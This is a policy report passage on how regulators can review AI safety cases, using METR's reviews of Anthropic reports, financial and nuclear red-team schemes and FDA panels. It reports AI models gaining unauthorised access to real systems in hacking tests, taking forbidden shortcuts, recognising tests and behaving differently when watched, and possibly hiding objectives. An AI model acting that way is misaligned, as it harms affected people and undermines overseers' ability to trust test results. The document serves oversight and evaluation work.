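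Barrett and colleagues praise Google DeepMind for stating its argument openly, publishing its tests and listing some of its own defeaters. They attribute the document's shortcomings to the state of the field. They also judge the document by the standard of a real deployment decision, which it may never have had to meet. A company that published less would have given them less to criticise, and they worry that their criticism might discourage others from publishing.

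The reviewers spent much of the four person-months reconstructing what the company had left out, such as an account of how the system might cause harm and an estimate of how serious that harm would be. They note that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before continuing. An agency that can send a filing back could therefore need far less staff time for its first reading than staffing estimates based on this review suggest. It could also ask the developer which parts of its case are weakest, ideally after its own reviewers have written down their answer.

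### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it could ask the company what had been left out. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text alongside the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the cuts reasonable and agreed that the risk was low.

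METR rates each claim on whether the company gives enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It then grades each objection. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a "significant" one casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a "critical" one probably would overturn it. This lets METR accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it, as it has done repeatedly.

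By questioning Anthropic, METR learned things it could not have learned from reading the company's report. At the start of the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Google disclosed a year later that this had happened in one of its own training runs. Anthropic at first described the training pressure on its models' reasoning as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

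In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several exchanges. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how much Anthropic could infer from its tests of the model's alignment, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

Other objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) required only a careful reading of a second document. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The model's system card, which Anthropic published separately, stated that five of them had at first answered that this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up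 might have pressured them.

Another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, also had a problem with a survey. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing response as negative. Anyone with the original responses could have caught this.

### Objections that disappear before publication

METR marks some of its objections as "resolved by private correspondence", meaning that Anthropic supplied information or reasoning that does not appear in its report. Readers can see that METR raised an objection, but they can't judge whether Anthropic's answer was good.

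Private answers can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability of the model. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the company's other experiments.

Objections also disappear when the company rewrites its report. After METR's first review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic revised the text, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. During the 2025 review, the number of significant issues had fallen from six to three. The revisions improved the reports, but someone who saw only the final versions would underestimate how much correction the companies' first drafts needed. METR (2026) published both reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and recommends that readers use the earlier one.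 An agency could preserve the same information by keeping every draft and requiring the developer to mark what changed.

METR has acknowledged that its early practice would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It had to take a lot on trust in its 2025 review. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to check whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the 2026 review of Opus 4.6 but did not use it.

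### Agreeing with a conclusion that the report does not establish

As Anthropic's models became more capable, METR continued to agree that the risk was low but relied less on the company's arguments. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A regulator reviewing a model before release would not have that evidence.

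METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, set out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"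 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This fairly light review reached a harsh verdict even though the report was well organised and detailed. Someone who read only the public text, without the withheld examples, could have criticised the same claims but would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

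In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The following month METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Using extensive internal data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

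The private version of the August report was also less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much lower figure.

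The reviewers' greater access did not give the public more to check. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on this point almost as much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

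Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra wants outsiders to spend less effort checking companies' arguments and more on producing and publishing their own evidence, which would also let others judge whether the evaluators are competent. An agency with few experts can't do much of that research, but it can refuse to accept an imprecise claim and leave the company to supply a better one, as the DeepMind reviewers might have done over "severe harm".

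### The incident Anthropic found while preparing for METR

Preparing for an outside review can lead a company to find problems before any reviewer sees the evidence. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of what its models did in the tests.

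That search used an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found them in August while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

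METR did not know about the January incident when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March. Its statement that the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents may still have been true, since the January incident happened during testing. But the incident would have been relevant to a review of the model's risks, and neither the report nor more than two dozen questions revealed it.

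An official with no AI expertise could have made the request that revealed the problem. For the example filing, an agency could ask for every log from every test of the safeguards, along with a signed statement of how the company searched for them. Even if the agency never read most of the logs, someone at the company would have to collect them. One incident isn't enough to establish how often this approach would work, and it depends on the company being willing to report what it finds.

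### When safety cases become paperwork

Critics worry that companies will learn to produce impressive safety cases without becoming safer. Their best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

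Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer the government appointed to investigate, found in The Nimrod Review (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they used the safety case to document what they already believed. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

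AI developers could easily fall into the same habit. They may have to produce a report for each new model under commercial pressure, and the quickest way is to update the previous one. A record without catastrophes is also tempting evidence, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying were. It is evidence of safety, but a rare disaster can take a long time to happen.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the people responsible for the Nimrod safety case failed to apply the method. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having organisations write their own instead of leaving it to contractors.

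Barrett and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method they used. They accept that a safety case does not by itself ensure that decision-makers understand the risks, and that it helps only if the organisation uses it to build understanding rather than as a "compliance deliverable". They also recommend that developers take responsibility for writing their own safety cases.

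This reply is only partly satisfying. A regulator usually demands a safety case because it can't be sure that a company has a good safety culture, so a method that depends on that culture is least reliable for the companies that most need checking. But the worst failures in the Nimrod safety case were easy to find. A reader who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have counted the open and unclassified hazards and seen that the work was unfinished. An agency could start its review of any AI safety case the same way, by listing the doubts the developer has raised and checking how many it has answered.

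## Using red teams to test safety claims

Someone who reads the example filing closely can find gaps in its argument but can't tell whether the safeguards would stop an attack nobody has tried. Finding out requires attacking the safeguards, and an agency that lacks the skill can commission others to do it, as financial and nuclear regulators have done for years.

### How British regulators have banks attacked

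Since 2014 the Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run CBEST, a scheme in which hired testers try to break into banks, insurers and payment systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for the firms that take part, describes four stages:

1. The regulator writes to the bank and names the services whose failure would do the most damage. The bank proposes which computer systems to test, and the two agree on what the attackers will try to achieve. This takes about six weeks.
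2. The bank hires two outside companies. One spends about ten weeks studying who might attack the bank and writing scenarios based on real attacks, and the other turns the scenarios into a plan. The regulator comments at a workshop, and the scenarios aren't final until they reflect its comments.
3. The testers attack the bank's live systems for about 14 weeks. Only a small group at the bank knows, so its defenders respond as they would to a real attack. The testers usually update the regulator every week.
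4. The testers report what they achieved, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. The regulator comments on the plan, then follows the repairs for six to 12 months or longer.

The Bank of England accredits both companies, and their senior staff must pass exams run by CREST, a membership body for security firms. The regulator does not carry out the attacks itself, but its teams include cyber specialists, who are needed to recognise a weak scenario at the workshop.

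Several rules make it harder for a bank to arrange an easy test. Its contracts for the test must let the regulator see draft reports on request, as well as final ones. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left a vulnerable system out of the test, warned its defenders, or pressed the testers for a more favorable report.

The Bank of England also acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law. If the testers get stuck, the bank being tested can let them past one defence so they have time to test the next. At the end, the testers say what else they could have achieved with more time. In the example filing, a similar rule would show whether the company has several layers of protection or depends on one.

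CBEST has no pass mark. Regulators publish anonymous findings so that other firms can learn from them. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) counts 469 successful "tactics", or steps in an attack, across 13 assessments, an average of 36 each. Some of the weaknesses were basic, such as poor passwords and systems without the latest security updates.

An AI developer would have less reason than a bank to want a hard test. A bank that overlooks a weakness may lose its own money, while most of the harm from a misused AI model falls on other people. A developer also gains from an easy test if the result determines whether it can release its model. Timing is also a problem, because a CBEST exercise takes nine to 12 months on average and a developer may have replaced its model by then.

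### TIBER-EU and DORA

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and let countries decide whether to use it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires the EU's most important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules for choosing firms, running the tests and fixing the weaknesses they reveal.

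As in Britain, the firm proposes what to test and the authority must approve it. An outside company supplies the intelligence used to design the scenarios, and the attackers get at least 12 weeks. Testers must be certified by an accredited body or follow a formal code of conduct. With the authority's approval, a firm may use its own staff as attackers, but it must use outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders.

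The firm then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan, and the authority issues a document confirming that the test followed the rules. Authorities in other EU countries accept this document, though it does not assess whether the firm's defences are good. AI agencies could adopt the same arrangement to avoid commissioning the same test several times.

### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

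Since 2005 the law has required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stage a mock attack on each American nuclear plant at least once every three years. NRC inspectors design the attack, and the attackers try to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor's core. If they succeed, the plant must correct the weakness or add temporary protection straight away.

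In the 1990s, the NRC tested each nuclear plant about once every eight years, and mock attackers exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half of them. More recently, it has typically reported no more than a few such failures a year, out of roughly 20 inspections. Plants strengthened their defences after September 2001, so much of the improvement is probably real.

The failure rate also depends on how hard the attackers try. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that plants had added guards or barriers for the earlier tests, and that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. Real attackers might have succeeded more often. The NRC then overhauled the tests, but the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the plants, to manage the new attackers.

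The NRC defines the size and equipment of the attacking force, so a plant that passes has shown only that it can stop a similar force. The example filing doesn't define its attackers. An agency could require the company to say whether its safeguards should stop an amateur working for an afternoon or a skilled team working for six months, and then choose testers to match.

### What a failed attack proves

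The 1% limit that follows from 300 failed attempts comes from a short formula, which an agency can apply to any number of attempts. Call the true success rate *p*. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all 300 fail with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% limit is the success rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099

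Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Successes this allows in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agency can also use the table in reverse, by deciding what success rate it could tolerate and then asking for enough attempts to test for it. If it could tolerate only one success in 10,000 attempts, it would need 30,000 failures in a row. At an hour per attempt, this would take one person working full time about 18 years. AI systems would have to make most of the attempts, and the agency would need evidence that they attack as well as skilled people do.

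The agency learns more from one successful attempt than from hundreds of failed ones. A single success raises the limit only from 1% to about 1.6%, but it proves that the safeguards can fail and gives the company a specific weakness to fix.

The arithmetic only works if the attempts are independent, and the 240 repeated attempts in the example filing were not. Real attackers don't act independently either, because they share what works. The 10,000 attempts might produce no successes for weeks and then thousands in a day after somebody posts a working attack online.

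The testers must also be as skilled as real attackers. If criminals are five times as likely as the testers to succeed on each attempt, the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to 5%, or 500 successes in 10,000 attempts. An agency with no technical expertise could check the testers by having another contractor plant known weaknesses in a practice version of the system. If the testers find only half of them, a clean result on the real system is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

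Finally, the system must behave the same way during the test as it does in use. When it doesn't, extra attempts are no help.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official laboratory pollution tests. Its engineers had written software that recognised test conditions, partly from how the driver moved the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could not have discovered this by repeating the laboratory test, because the cars would have passed every time.

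Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring cars' emissions on the road. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens had emitted five to 35 times the limit, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it. California's regulator ran its own tests and spent more than a year questioning the company. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

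The university team that measured Volkswagen's emissions needed portable equipment and a few cars, but didn't need to read the company's code. An AI agency could likewise test released models through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company can't give the agency a special version. This would catch a company that cheats, but it might not be enough if the model itself can tell tests from real use.

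### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can acquire it during training without the company intending it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how it can mislead testers, because the model may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities or act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk Hobbhahn gave in November 2025, put evaluation awareness at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. A year later, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that the model considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure the rate of increase, but the change is very large.

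A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Using tools that read a model's internal signals, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

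A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The researcher calls the work tentative. It took a couple of days and used the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests.

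In the worst case for the example filing, the model recognises 96% of the attempts as tests and refuses every one it recognises. Only 12 of the 300 attempts would then show how it treats real users, and 12 failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of 22%. The actual situation is probably better, because AISI's figure is for tests of a model's alignment, which may be easier to recognise than attacks on its safeguards. Developers can also use separate filters, which would work the same way whether or not the model recognised a test.

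Models also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, while AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI then repeated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often assumed its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss an unfavourable result by saying that the model knew it was a test.

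Good results are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the same investigation, but that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. A small agency is unlikely to settle a question on which two expert teams disagree. Apollo Research (2026) expects good results to become even harder to interpret, because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

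### Whether tests of behaviour can support the claims

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that governments are asking for proof that tests of behaviour can't provide. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests can show that a model has an ability, or that its errors stay within certain bounds, but they object to using tests to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective in every test leaves the same record as a model that has none, so a reviewer who initially thinks the two equally likely has no reason to change that view, whether the model has passed 300 tests or three million.

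Seth and Sankarapu want outside reviewers to examine the model's internal workings as well. Developers would supply three kinds of evidence for a claim: a detector that reads the model's internal signals, an experiment showing which parts of the model produce the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Reviewers would reproduce the results in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, whatever it was.

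In some research, detectors caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, an agency would have many false alarms to check if deception is rare. If ten of 10,000 responses were deceptive, the detectors would wrongly flag about 100 honest ones. The full method is also not yet practical for the largest models.

Critics can reply that aviation and medical regulators already make good decisions using tests and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how aircraft and medical devices can fail, while nobody knows the equivalent limits for frontier AI.

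They take more seriously the objection that internal evidence could also give false assurance, since a detector may work in trials without having found what matters. They therefore want three kinds of evidence that agree. If trials of the method fail, they would have governments ask developers for narrower claims.

Other researchers would avoid the question of whether a model has hidden objectives by restricting what it can do, so that it can't cause much harm even if it has them. Seth and Sankarapu support this, but they point out that many laws require information about the model itself.

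Seth and Sankarapu's argument applies most strongly to a model that never reveals its hidden aims. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of runs when told that its behaviour was being measured, so ordinary tests can catch imperfect concealment. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely found hidden objectives by studying behaviour alone. Meanwhile, an agency can accept red-team results as evidence that safeguards stopped particular attacks, and ask for other evidence when a company claims that its model has no hidden aims.

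### Government testing of AI models

AISI gets unusually deep access when a developer agrees to a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI's hacking tests of Mythos 5 used a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. This let AISI measure what the model could do if somebody removed or defeated the safeguards.

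But a developer can also decline to submit a model. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI had then paused its riskiest cyber tests because of the July incident, though this may be unrelated to Anthropic's decision. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agency that commissions attacks by AI agents needs similar precautions, including giving someone the authority to stop a test.

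UK AISI's tests are much shorter than those for banks. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes automated tests that take a few days, fuller ones that take one to two weeks, and expert red teaming that takes several weeks. Worrying results at one level lead to more intensive testing at the next. This saves effort, but a model that performs below its ability in the automated tests might never reach the experts. The institute also thought the science was too new for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

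Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the US government finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities by its August 2026 deadline. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't judge how much testing happens during the 30-day access period.

| Scheme | Can the company refuse? | Who attacks | Time allowed | If an attack succeeds |
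|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Not in practice | Accredited testers hired by the bank | About 14 weeks | Bank makes repairs, regulator follows them |
| DORA | No | Outside testers, sometimes the firm's own | At least 12 weeks | Firm sends the authority a repair plan |
| NRC mock attacks | No | A team managed by the industry | A few days, every three years | Plant corrects the weakness at once |
| AISI | Yes | Government staff | Days to several weeks | Company decides |
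| US framework | Yes | Not public | Up to 30 days | Not public |

AISI is independent in a way that CBEST testers aren't, because taxpayers fund it and the developer doesn't choose who does the work. The bank pays CBEST testers, but it can't easily avoid the test. AISI has no plans to acquire the power to require tests. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The AI Office could combine the two approaches by using its own experts and its power to demand access.

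### Whether companies act on the findings

A successful attack improves safety only if somebody fixes the weakness it exposes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence that AI companies make such fixes. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and specialist organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 211 unfavourable findings about particular models or developers that might involve a safety hazard, and judged that 179 of them involved a significant risk.

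For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted a response only if the company announced a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The study doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. Companies may have fixed some weaknesses without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. OpenAI repaired the vulnerabilities that AISI found before GPT-5's release, so companies do sometimes respond, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they have.

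Under CBEST, the bank confirms to the regulator when it has completed each repair. An AI regulator could likewise require a company to confirm that it has fixed the weakness behind each successful attack, then pay the original testers to try again. The testers would have to vary the attack, because a company can block one exact version and leave the underlying weakness in place. The regulator's staff could track unfinished repairs and chase late ones without knowing how the attacks work.

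## Independent expert panels

An agency that commissions a red team still needs someone to interpret the results. If its staff can't, it can convene an *expert panel*, a group of outside specialists who study the evidence together and advise the agency. Drug, pesticide and food regulators have used panels for decades, and the EU has had one for AI since June 2026.

### Four choices in designing a panel

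How much a panel helps a weak agency depends on who appoints its members, what they may see, who sets their questions, and whether the agency must follow their advice.

An agency that appoints its own panel can choose people with the skills it lacks. But it may mistake a candidate's confidence for expertise, and if its leaders have already made up their minds, they can choose members who agree with them. Having another body nominate the candidates makes both problems less likely, though it takes longer.

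The faults a panel can find depend on what information it can access. To see confidential material such as the testers' logs, members have to accept limits on what they tell the public.

How much an agency learns from a panel depends heavily on how it words its questions. If a developer reports that all 300 attempts to bypass its safeguards failed, and the agency asks only whether they did, the panel has to say yes. The agency would learn far more by asking whether those failures justify the claim that the safeguards hold. An agency with little expertise may not think of that question, so it gains a lot from letting the panel add its own.

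Binding advice from a panel would protect a weak agency from a company's lobbying. It would also give specialists in attacking models the power to decide how much risk the public should accept, which isn't a technical question. An agency can ignore advice that isn't binding, but doing so is embarrassing if the advice is published.

### How an FDA advisory committee works

The FDA has about 50 advisory committees and panels. The director of the division reviewing a product usually decides whether to consult one, and the FDA makes the final decision. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, a study of 88 meetings, found that a typical meeting had 15 members, half of whom had joined temporarily, usually for their knowledge of the subject.

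The company and the FDA's reviewers each normally write a briefing paper. At the meeting, the company presents its case, the reviewers present theirs, and members question both. Anyone who has registered can speak at a public hearing. The members then discuss the FDA's questions. They all vote at the same moment, so that nobody can wait to see how the others vote, and then explain their votes one by one. The FDA generally publishes a transcript within 90 days.

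Companies prepare heavily for committee meetings. A 2006 planning document, *Abbreviated timeline FDA CHPA seminar fall 06*, schedules a mock committee meeting about three months ahead and rehearsals until the final week. The public may get the briefing papers only two business days before the meeting. Public Citizen's *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting* asks for five to seven, which seems modest given that the papers can run to hundreds of pages.

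An FDA advisory committee resembles the judge in a debate between the company and the FDA's reviewers, each of which submits a briefing paper. A small AI agency could recruit 15 excellent panellists and still have nobody to write a paper challenging the developer's submission. It would do better to pay an outside critic to write one than to send the panel the submission alone.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

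*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared the votes at 376 advisory committee meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the FDA did afterwards. The agency departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports 62 cases in which the FDA was stricter than the committee recommended and 21 in which it was more lenient. Of the 62 stricter decisions, 48 concerned new products, 29 of which later won approval. In 12 of the 21 more lenient cases, the committee had wanted a safety measure for a product already on sale, such as a new warning, and the FDA had not adopted it within a year. Only 27 meetings concerned such measures, so this happened in nearly half of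 them.

This is worrying for AI, because a panel will often be advising on a model already in use. But some of the 12 cases may have been delays rather than refusals. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 2010 to 2021 with a longer follow-up, and found that the FDA acted in line with 23 of 26 votes on safety measures.

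Their results for new drugs seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. In 20 of 25 disagreements, the FDA approved a drug that its committee had voted against. Most of the difference arises because the two groups of researchers stopped counting at different points.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved within a year | FDA approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 85% | 97% |
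| Against approval | 12% | 33% |

Many of the later approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had new evidence, but the FDA seldom asked the committee to review it.

Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of votes overall. They point out that this doesn't prove the committees changed the FDA's decisions. Members may have predicted what the agency would do, or the agency may have organised the committee to favour the decision it wanted. A less expert agency might agree with its panel even more often because it has no view of its own.

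### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known decision to go against a panel's vote concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. After analysing more data, the company found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

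In November 2020 the committee received a joint briefing document from Biogen and the FDA instead of two separate papers. The FDA's clinical reviewers argued that the successful trial was persuasive. One of the agency's statisticians disagreed, but the dissenting review was in an appendix. When the FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

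The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. It used a faster procedure for drugs that improve a measure likely to predict a benefit, in this case amyloid. An FDA official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, so they never voted on the argument behind the approval. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

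Several large hospitals refused to give patients aducanumab, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage mostly to people in clinical trials. A congressional investigation later that year called the approval process "rife with irregularities". In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the further trial the FDA had required. It said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

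Hospitals and Medicare could read the trial results, so the vote may not have changed their decisions. Still, it let anyone without a statistician see that nearly every expert the FDA had consulted was unconvinced. An AI agency's panel could inform the companies and public bodies that buy a model in the same way. The agency should also have to go back to the panel if it changes its grounds for accepting a model. For example, if the panel rejects the claim that the safeguards hold, the agency shouldn't accept the model because it seems too weak to be dangerous without asking the panel about that too.

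### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA used its committees much less in 2025. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said that meetings on individual drugs took "a tremendous amount of work" and that he didn't think they were needed, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He argued that the public could learn as much from the rejection letters the FDA had begun to publish. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a letter explains a decision after the agency has made it, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand.

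BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports seven advisory committee meetings that year, compared with an average of 12 between 2021 and 2024. The FDA went against three of the seven votes, though seven is too few to establish a trend. For one meeting in May, a hiring freeze kept the agency from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases under discussion. The FDA also held separate panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy, and critics called these panels one-sided.

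FDA commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and by July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had decided to restore routine use of the agency's advisory committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026).

One of the first tests concerned seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for purposes such as healing wounds and losing weight. The committee had to advise whether pharmacies could make them to order. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the committee had only three voting members before the FDA expanded it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that most of eight new members had ties to the peptide industry, and that they almost always voted to lift the restrictions. A government spokesperson said that they had all passed the usual ethics checks.

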